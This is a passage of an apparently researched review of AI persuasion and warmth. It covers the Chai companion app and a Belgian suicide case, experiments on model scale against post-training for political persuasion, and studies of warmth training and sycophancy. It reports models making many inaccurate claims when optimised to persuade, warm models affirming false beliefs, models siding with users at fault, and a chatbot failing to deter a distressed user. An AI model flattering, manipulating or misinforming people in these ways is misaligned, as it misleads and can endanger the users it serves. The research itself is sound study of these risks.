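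It is even harder to establish whether the chatbot caused his death. Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, had known about the case for weeks before La Libre published it. His article *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023) explains why VRT had not run the story. Verheyden had wanted to know whether the man had earlier psychological problems, might have been psychotic or was taking medication that affects behaviour. The family's intermediary rejected the questions as intrusive, and VRT did not take part in the interview. Verheyden thought the small part of the conversations made public showed, at most, that the chatbot had not stopped the man.

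This caution is reasonable. Pierre was in distress long before he opened the app, and he may have sought out Eliza because of it. Chai claimed five million users in 2023, and in any group that large some people will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. But an existing illness doesn't make the conversations harmless. Six weeks of constant agreement could matter most to someone who is already unwell. His widow and psychiatrist also knew him far better than any outside commentator.

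A character running on a small and fairly weak model became the centre of a man's life within six weeks, by his widow's account. A more capable model might have recognised the danger and responded better, or it might have been even harder to leave. The missing safeguard didn't require a more capable model, since Chai added a basic version soon after learning of the death while still using the same kind of model.

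### Chai in 2025 and 2026

Chai no longer depends on GPT-J. In a funding announcement, Chai (2025) described a blend of ten 24-billion-parameter models and reported over 60% more engagement than with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did not explain how it had tuned or tested GPT-4o, so this comparison may have the same weakness as the earlier one. That year the company trained a 32-billion-parameter model for social interaction, according to the press release *CHAI* (680 The Fan).

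In early 2026 Chai switched to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so a very large one takes less computation to run than an ordinary model of the same size. Simplify's *Chai*, a company profile on a jobs site, summarises a June 2026 announcement in which Chai reported testing versions of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and Gemma-4. These are open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, modify and run, and they are far more capable than GPT-J. Reinforcement learning on Chai's latest model raised day-30 retention by 4%.

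This history is evidence for the capability side. If users wanted only a fluent model with a good persona, Chai, which pays for about a billion messages a day, would have had little reason to give up its cheap 6-billion-parameter model. *Applied Research*, the company's research page, says it is well known that larger models perform better, and credits all of Chai's growth to better AI. But Chai uses "better" to mean better at engaging users and making money, and it still tests its models against what users do. Larger models can also follow a character's instructions more closely and keep track of a longer story, which would make a persona more convincing. In terms of the earlier equation, Chai seems to have found that capability and persona work well together, though it had already reached a million users by early 2022, before its models were very capable.

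Chai's reported user figures are hard to reconcile. Irvine and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the app had millions of daily users, but in 2025 Chai said that daily users had grown from 800,000 to 2 million since January 2024. Both could be right if the number fell in between. In the same announcement, Chai said the average session had risen from 60 to 90 minutes. In October 2026, according to Simplify, the company reported more than 1 million daily users and over 10 million users in the past twelve months. The growth in revenue is clearer. Annualized revenue rose from $20 million at the start of 2025 to over $100 million by July 2026. The company had around 15 staff that month, according to a press release (PRUnderground, 2026).

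Chai's safety measures have become more extensive too. In February, Chai (2026) announced an update to its system, which now includes a classifier that checks conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm as they happen. If a user expresses distress, the character is supposed to point them to a helpline, a mental health professional or someone they trust. The company also logs conversations so that it can audit them in anonymised form. If these changes work, they address the failure in the Belgian case more directly than a smaller model would, but Chai's first attempt in 2023 did not stop reporters from obtaining dangerous material.

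In July 2026 Apple was reviewing a new version of the app, which Beauchamp called the safest Chai had released. On 22 October the iPhone app disappeared from the App Store, according to Simplify, which gives no reason. Chai had begun offering a web version that month, and existing users could keep their conversations and subscriptions.

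## Political persuasion experiments: model size against later training

Chai's researchers measured how long people kept talking, but not what they believed afterwards. Researchers who study political persuasion record people's opinions before and after a conversation, though their experiments rarely involve a character that anyone would become attached to. Some of these experiments also vary a model's size and its later training separately.

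*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest of these experiments. UK adults recruited through Prolific rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and used 707 statements, balanced between left and right. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference, in points, between the average final rating of the people who talked with it and that of the control group.

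Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so there were 42,357 different people. That is still enough to detect differences of less than a point.

### How much scale added

To isolate scale, Hackenburg and colleagues took open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and gave them all the same later training, on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute added 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). When they included commercial models, the figure was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). They put the effect of a leading model in spring 2025 at 10.6 points, so the pooled result is

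effect ≈ 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute ÷ compute of a leading model).

This is good evidence for the capability side. The 405-billion-parameter model used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest one. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, that comes to almost 7 points. No single prompt or training method in the study made as large a difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that persuasiveness increases with scale.

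Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, the pattern mostly disappears. The slope was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so the results for these models alone are consistent with both no effect of scale and the full 1.59 points. The table lists four of these models. Their compute figures are outside estimates because the companies don't publish their own.

| Model | Estimated pre-training FLOP | Effect on opinion |
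|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3-beta | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 points |

The most and least persuasive of the four are both versions of GPT-4o, the model whose warmth later led users to campaign for its return. As far as outsiders know, the two versions differ only in post-training. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared them directly in the third experiment, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. OpenAI has not published its methods, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training caused the difference, or whether a friendlier manner contributed.

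### Training a small model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters to be persuasive, using two methods. The first was to fine-tune the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The second was best-of-N selection, in which a reward model chose among at least twelve candidate replies. The reward model had been trained on 56,283 conversations to predict opinion change. Selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times as much pre-training compute.

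However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was not small. At every turn, this large model read the small model's drafts and picked the best one. Imitation, which would have produced a small model that could persuade without help, failed. Chai's reward model had only 124 million parameters, but it predicted whether a user would write back, which is probably easier than predicting whether someone will change their mind about tax policy. It would be useful to know whether a small reward model could also predict changes of mind.

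Selection helped commercial models much less. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. The researchers suspect that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

A smaller study also suggests that later training affects persuasiveness. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts about ten divisive issues. A model with extra training in persuasion changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than its predecessor did, while a further training stage added nothing. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. This is surprising because GPT-4 has been persuasive in much larger experiments, and it is a reason for some caution about the study's other results.

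### What a compute cap would remove

A rule limiting pre-training compute to a tenth of what a leading model used in spring 2025 would have lowered the formula's predicted effect by 15%, from 10.6 points to 9.0. A limit of one hundredth would have lowered it by 30%, to 7.4 points. These predictions are more reliable than forecasts about larger future models because the experiments included many models below both limits.

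The next table compares these reductions with the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The last column gives the change in compute that would have the same effect as each one, calculated from the 1.59-point slope.

| Change | Effect on opinion | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at one tenth | −1.6 points | 10 times less |
| Cap at one hundredth | −3.2 points | 100 times less |
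| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | about 160 times more |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 points | about 29 times more |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | about 28 times more |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.6 points | about 2.5 times more |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 points | about 1.9 times more |

The conversions are rough. Given the uncertainty in the slope, the 160 could be anything from 44 to about 1,900. But even at 44, one unexplained update to a commercial model changed its persuasiveness by more than a tenfold cap would.

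Halving the persuasive effect would require about 2,000 times less training compute. For Grok-3-beta, that would leave roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, which people can run on a laptop. A cap at one tenth of Grok-3-beta's compute would still permit GPT-4o, and therefore also the reward model that made the small Llama so persuasive.

Even if every developer already used the best available post-training methods, a cap that cut pre-training compute tenfold would still reduce persuasion by 1.6 points. Because post-training can improve reasoning as well as manner, some of the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o may reflect capability that such a cap wouldn't affect.

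### The minimum fluency for persuasion

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied how weak a model can be before it stops persuading anyone. The experiment involved 25,982 US adults and 24 models, the smallest of which had 70 million parameters. Participants did not converse with a model but read one message of around 200 words on one of ten issues, such as abolishing the electoral college.

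The average message moved opinions by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, the best commercial models in the test. The best-fitting curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would move opinions by less than one point more than a model with 300 billion.

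The researchers then looked for what the larger models did better. They scored every message on three yes-or-no questions:

- Is it mostly legible English?
- Is it on the topic?
- Does it argue for the side it should?

Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 for task completion had no persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the analysis accounted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasion. Message length, readability, and emotional or moral words didn't predict it either. Larger models may therefore have been more persuasive mainly because they completed the task more reliably, and the commercial models already completed it perfectly.

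The researchers treat this explanation as tentative, because they didn't design the experiment to test it and the score could reflect some other skill that grows with model size. The explanation is consistent with the idea from the first section that capability matters up to basic fluency and much less beyond it.

In the later conversation experiments, however, the gains from scale did not level off. A curve that could flatten fitted no better than a straight line. Greater capability may help more in a conversation than in a short message, because the model has to answer objections it could not have prepared for. Conversation was also more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where reading a message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points and talking with the model moved them by 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using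 AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction or for messages tailored to the reader, but its sample was much smaller.

### Why facts did better than stories

In each conversation in the *Science* study, the model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was to use facts and evidence. Others were to tell personal stories, appeal to what similar people think, or present a policy in terms of the user's own values (moral reframing). Another was to draw out the user's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The simplest was just to be as persuasive as it could.

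Instructing the model to use facts produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. The next-best instruction beat the simplest by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.30 points per claim. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. Across everything the researchers varied, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion, and 75% among commercial models.

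Making many claims may work so well because people adjust their opinions a little with each new piece of information, whatever their politics. Earlier research on voters supports this explanation. Another possible explanation is that a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument a particular listener cares about. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

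Deep canvassing and storytelling use up turns that could have carried facts, which may partly explain why they were less persuasive. They may also suit an AI badly, since it has no personal experiences to tell and people may find it less empathetic. But when Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against debaters and other people in 2026, the human persuaders who relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

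Information density explains only part of the reward model's effect. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. An extra claim may count for more when there are few to begin with, but much of the gain probably came from something else in the chosen replies, such as better arguments or a more appealing tone. The researchers don't identify it.

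### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, and rated 81% as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o's claims were also about 12.5 points less likely to be accurate than those of the older version. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

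The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of making many claims and are not more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and became, if anything, a little less persuasive. That test was weak, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But a model's false claims also didn't predict how persuasive it was once the analysis accounted for its total number of claims.

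A model plausibly has only a handful of reliable facts about a topic such as rail fares, so it has to use less reliable claims when it must produce twenty-five. The reward model's score also gave no credit for accuracy.

Combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

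Among models with the same later training, larger ones were reliably more accurate, so a cap on model size might reduce persuasion a little while increasing the share of false claims. Users are unlikely to notice, because in the 2026 experiments the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Larger models are not always more accurate, though. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 points more accurate than GPT-4.5.

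### Newer models and the role of manner

The experiments with debaters included several models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and provide the best evidence on whether these models persuade through manner or through information. As described in the first section, the AI lost its whole advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. These limits made the same models, with the same knowledge, 4.2 points less persuasive, more than the loss predicted from a hundredfold cut in compute.

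With this restriction, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by almost 12 points on each scale. Their sense of being understood and their enjoyment fell by about half as much. The AI also seemed 7.5 points more human to them, even though it persuaded them less. If its influence had depended on seeming like a likeable person, the short, slow replies should have made it more persuasive.

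This is evidence that political persuasion by AI relies on information more than on charm. But participants also felt less understood when the models made fewer claims, so feeling understood may have contributed too. None of these experiments varied the warmth of the same model's persona while holding the facts constant, so they provide little evidence about how much a very charismatic persona could add.

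People's beliefs about the speaker seem to affect how persuasive it is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics in three short rounds. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A persona that seems neutral or friendly could therefore have an advantage before it makes its first argument.

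Manner may also matter more when the goal is to get people to act. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, how much people felt they had learned correlated closely with changes in their opinions (r = 0.87 across conditions), but not with whether they signed (r = −0.15). The most effective approach let the model freely mix emotional appeals, requests for small commitments, concrete planning and other techniques. It raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 16.2 for giving facts about the issue.

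In the last of the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers for donations to Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked with the AI gave almost 15 pence more on average than those who talked with a fundraiser. They also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, but they rated it higher on every other measure too, so the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

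### Capability gains and differences between developers

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 US participants, on a $15 minimum wage and lower college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, so their percentages cannot be compared with points on a 0 to 100 scale. They attribute the persuasiveness of newer models to recent gains in general capability.

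In the first experiment in August 2025, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison favours the chatbots somewhat, because a seven-turn conversation takes longer than a 30-to-60-second video. But in a very similar earlier experiment, the team had found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements, which suggests that the chatbots had become more persuasive.

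Their data also allow a comparison that they don't make themselves. Both experiments used Grok 4, but the second used newer models from the other three companies. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 1.0 point behind Grok, and GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead. Google's lead also grew, and all three companies gained on Grok on the tuition question too. The margins of error are wide, and the chatbot always argued against the participant's own view in the second experiment but not in the first. Still, the newer models consistently did better relative to Grok than the models they replaced, as the capability explanation predicts.

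The ranking by developer is harder to explain by capability. Averaged over both topics in the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinions by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. All four were among the most capable models of their time. Claude also came first in the earlier experiment, although Grok narrowly beat GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage. A stable ranking among models of roughly similar ability suggests that each company's post-training has a lasting influence, though the experiments can't show which part of it matters.

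Chen and colleagues told half the chatbots to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study. It helped Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5's effect was only 11.0 points with it, compared with 20.4 without it. That 9.4-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point gap between the best and worst developers. More facts are evidently not always better, at least for models that choose a good strategy without that instruction.

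To see how GPT-5 behaved when it chose its own strategies, the researchers had another model rate ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. GPT-5 stood out for suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and this was also the strategy most closely linked to changed opinions. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link to opinion change, and openly arguing with the user was linked to less change. These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the user has started to agree, and more likely to argue with someone who resists.

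### How long the effects last and who would listen

One month after the first *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation. Ten months after the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had mostly faded and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, when participants received a new bonus, those who had talked with the AI did not give detectably more than anyone else.

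A more basic objection is that participants were taking a paid survey in which talking with the chatbot was the task, whereas voters can close the window. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average, so the conversations must have held some interest. But they had already agreed to pay attention when they signed up.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper from Chen and colleagues' team, divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments like these measure acceptance among people who have already received the message. If a campaign's chatbot moves opinions by 10 points, but only one voter in fifty talks with it for long enough, the average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points. The paper concluded that chatbots probably did not pose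 a substantial threat to democracy at the time, because campaigns could not easily get enough voters to talk to them.

That obstacle may be shrinking. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Companion apps hold attention even more easily. By Chai's own figures, its average session in 2025 was ten times as long as a conversation in the *Science* study. A charismatic persona could therefore increase an AI's political influence by keeping people talking, even if no single argument became more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

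## Training models to be warm: accuracy and user trust

None of the political persuasion experiments isolated the effect of warmth, a friendly, empathetic and affirming style of reply. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer and measured how their accuracy changed. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, following a 2025 preprint. Other researchers have tested whether people trust a warm chatbot more, and mostly found that they don't.

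### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 chatbot replies, from a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. They balanced the selection across factual questions, advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and everything else. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged.

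The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. To check that the training worked, they used a score called SocioT Warmth, which measures whether a text sounds more like a friend or a stranger. GPT-2, the old model that Chai used to predict whether users would write back, estimates how probable the reply is after an opening such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". In simplified form,

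warmth = log P(reply | a friend said it) − log P(reply | a stranger said it).

The full version also uses lovers, mentors and idols on the warm side and enemies, examiners and dictators on the cold side. Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

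### Effects on accuracy

The models answered questions from four existing tests in their own words. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a sample of its grades.

| Test | What it covers | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Requests that invite conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
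| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.43 percentage points on average, a relative increase of about 60%. The increases given in the paper's abstract are 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

The researchers then added personal remarks to the same questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

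Warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who has been feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model answers that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model says it is sorry the user is feeling down and continues, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

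Warmth training increased errors in all five models, so greater capability did not prevent the effect. Capability still helped, because GPT-4o remained the most accurate of the five after the training. Replacing it with a smaller model would also have increased errors.

### Alternative explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its new style, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked the warm models for such damage. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A developer who ran only these tests would conclude that the warmth training had done little harm. A capability cap based on such scores would treat the warm and original versions of most of these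 models as equivalent.

Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies tend to be slightly less accurate. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative check, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o were trained on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, depending on the model and the type of question. Instructing the three models to be warm, without training, produced smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. But when the question contained a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

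Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that isolating the effect of warmth requires a missing comparison with a model trained on the same kind of conversations, but without rewriting them. They made this comparison with three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations. The table averages their results on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

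| Model | Accuracy before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Training on either the original replies or the warm ones lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training data, which are long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

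This is a serious problem for the Llama-8B result, since that was also the only model whose general knowledge declined in the *Nature* study, but it is less serious for the three larger models. If the conversations themselves reduced accuracy, cold training should have reduced it in these models too, and it mostly didn't. The evidence that warmth itself reduces accuracy is therefore good for models of 32 billion parameters and above, but weak for the smallest. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the unedited replies would help to show whether the conversations themselves reduce accuracy in larger models.

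Shi and colleagues also found that a warm model can stay accurate. When they trained the same three models on 4,803 warm examples that resembled the test questions, accuracy on the three tests fell by less than a point on average. But the models scored lower on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, DeepSeek's from 68% to 55% and Qwen's from 31% to 22%. The honesty test had only 125 questions, so Qwen's drop could be chance.

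Versions that matched their tone to the task did better on honesty, at 42%, 62% and 51%. These models were direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users and warm only when someone needed emotional support. Both versions were trained on the same user messages, so the difference must come from how the replies were written. That fits Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation better than it fits a mismatch in the data.

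The warmth score, SocioT Warmth, also has a weakness. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate the empathy of individual replies, then compared pairs of replies to the same question. SocioT Warmth matched the order of the human ratings in only 31% of comparisons, while GPT-4o matched it in 78%. However, empathy and warmth aren't quite the same, and the *Nature* study did not rely on the score alone.

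### Sycophancy in agreeable characters

Companion apps often create a character through written instructions rather than training. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai tested whether agreeable characters are more sycophantic in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026). They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each model first filled in a 40-item personality questionnaire as each character, which produced an agreeableness score. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a question such as "Don't you agree?"

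In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. This correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B (r = 0.87) and showed no clear pattern with model size. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything regardless of its persona. In the largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, agreeable personas agreed slightly less often than disagreeable ones. The researchers suggest that a model's architecture and training may matter more than its size.

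A high correlation doesn't mean that the characters agreed often. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of opinions without a persona but with only 5% on average when it played a character. All nine models with a positive correlation were less sycophantic on average with a persona than without one. Giving a chatbot a character may therefore make it less sycophantic than the default assistant, unless the character is very agreeable. Many of the opinions were about ethics, politics or personal choices, where agreeing is not necessarily a mistake.

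These models were small, but much more capable ones are sycophantic too. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, using longer conversations. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, so developers can change this behaviour without changing a model's capability. But seven of the eight then more often withheld validation that users deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe. Even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of the four models given it.

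### Do people believe warm chatbots more?

A warm model that makes more mistakes does the most harm if people also trust it more. Two experiments from May 2026 changed a chatbot's tone and kept its content the same to test whether warmth increases trust.

In the first study, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions. One asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The correct answer is a tigress, but chatbots sometimes say a mosquito. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right three times and wrong three times. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a neutral version or a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Participants could check the answers anywhere online, while a browser extension recorded which sites they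 visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.030; 95% interval 1.1 to 3.9, calculated from the published estimate). Warmth had no detectable effect on overall agreement with the chatbot, accuracy or how often people checked.

Yazan and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that warmth leads people to accept wrong answers in particular. The estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). A slight tendency to agree with a friendly chatbot, whether it is right or wrong, would explain both estimates. The result for wrong answers was also the only significant one among eight main tests of warmth, so it could be due to chance.

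Personal habits had a much clearer influence on whether people checked the answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check other sources.

The second experiment found that warmth can make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve money that experts wanted to set aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. Participants then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral. It also explained the arguments either in general terms or through the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

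The neutral assistant without personal references was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personal references alone reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding both left it about as persuasive as the original version. Averaged over the versions with and without personal references, warmth reduced persuasion by only about 1.5 points.

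Neither change had a detectable effect on trust or on decisions. With every version of the assistant, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The assistant was very influential, but not because it was charming. The researchers suggest that praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent or too eager to persuade, though they didn't test these explanations.

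Both experiments compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. Participants rated even the neutral versions 4.8 and 4.5 for warmth on a scale from 1 to 7. A cold chatbot might have lost more trust. The conversations were also brief, and participants had no relationship with the chatbot that could have made them care about its approval.

A larger experiment also found that manner had little effect on trust. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss topics such as taxes on the rich with GPT-5. The model was either extroverted or introverted, and argued either for or against the proposal. People rated the extroverted version as warmer (3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0) but did not trust it significantly more, and it changed their opinions by the same amount as the introverted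 version. They sent it slightly more messages (6.3 on average, compared with 5.7), which would interest a company that optimises for engagement.

Shared opinions had a much clearer effect. People found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it argued for what they already believed, but their opinions changed more when it disagreed with them.

### Agreement and users' judgement

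If people trust a chatbot because it agrees with them, the sycophancy that came with warmth training may matter more than the friendly tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when people ask AI about conflicts in their lives. In the final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, they report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

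One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder quotes GPT-4o's reply to someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins: "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". The top-voted human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins.

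The researchers then had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI for eight rounds. They set up one version of the AI to endorse the user's actions and another not to. Afterwards, people who had talked with the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in another experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in an invented dispute and read an AI's reply to it.

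People preferred the sycophantic version, even though it impaired their judgement. In both experiments they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The replies to the invented disputes were in either a humanlike or a machine-like style, and sycophancy had its effect in both, so the AI did not need to sound like a friend to have this influence.

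Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about fairly minor conflicts, but not whether they later apologised. They also compared two AIs without including a group that had no conversation. Some of the difference may therefore come from the less agreeable AI persuading people that they were wrong, which would still be influence, but of a more useful kind.

Tone and agreement may also work together in ways these experiments could not detect. Yazan and colleagues kept the chatbot's answers the same in both conditions, so the warm version could not agree with users more. In the *Nature* study, warmth training made models agree more with false beliefs, but no users talked with them. An experiment that let people talk freely with the original and warm versions of one of those models could measure both effects at once.

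Developers have a commercial reason to make models more agreeable. If they train a model on user ratings or on how often people return, sycophantic replies tend to score well. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic.

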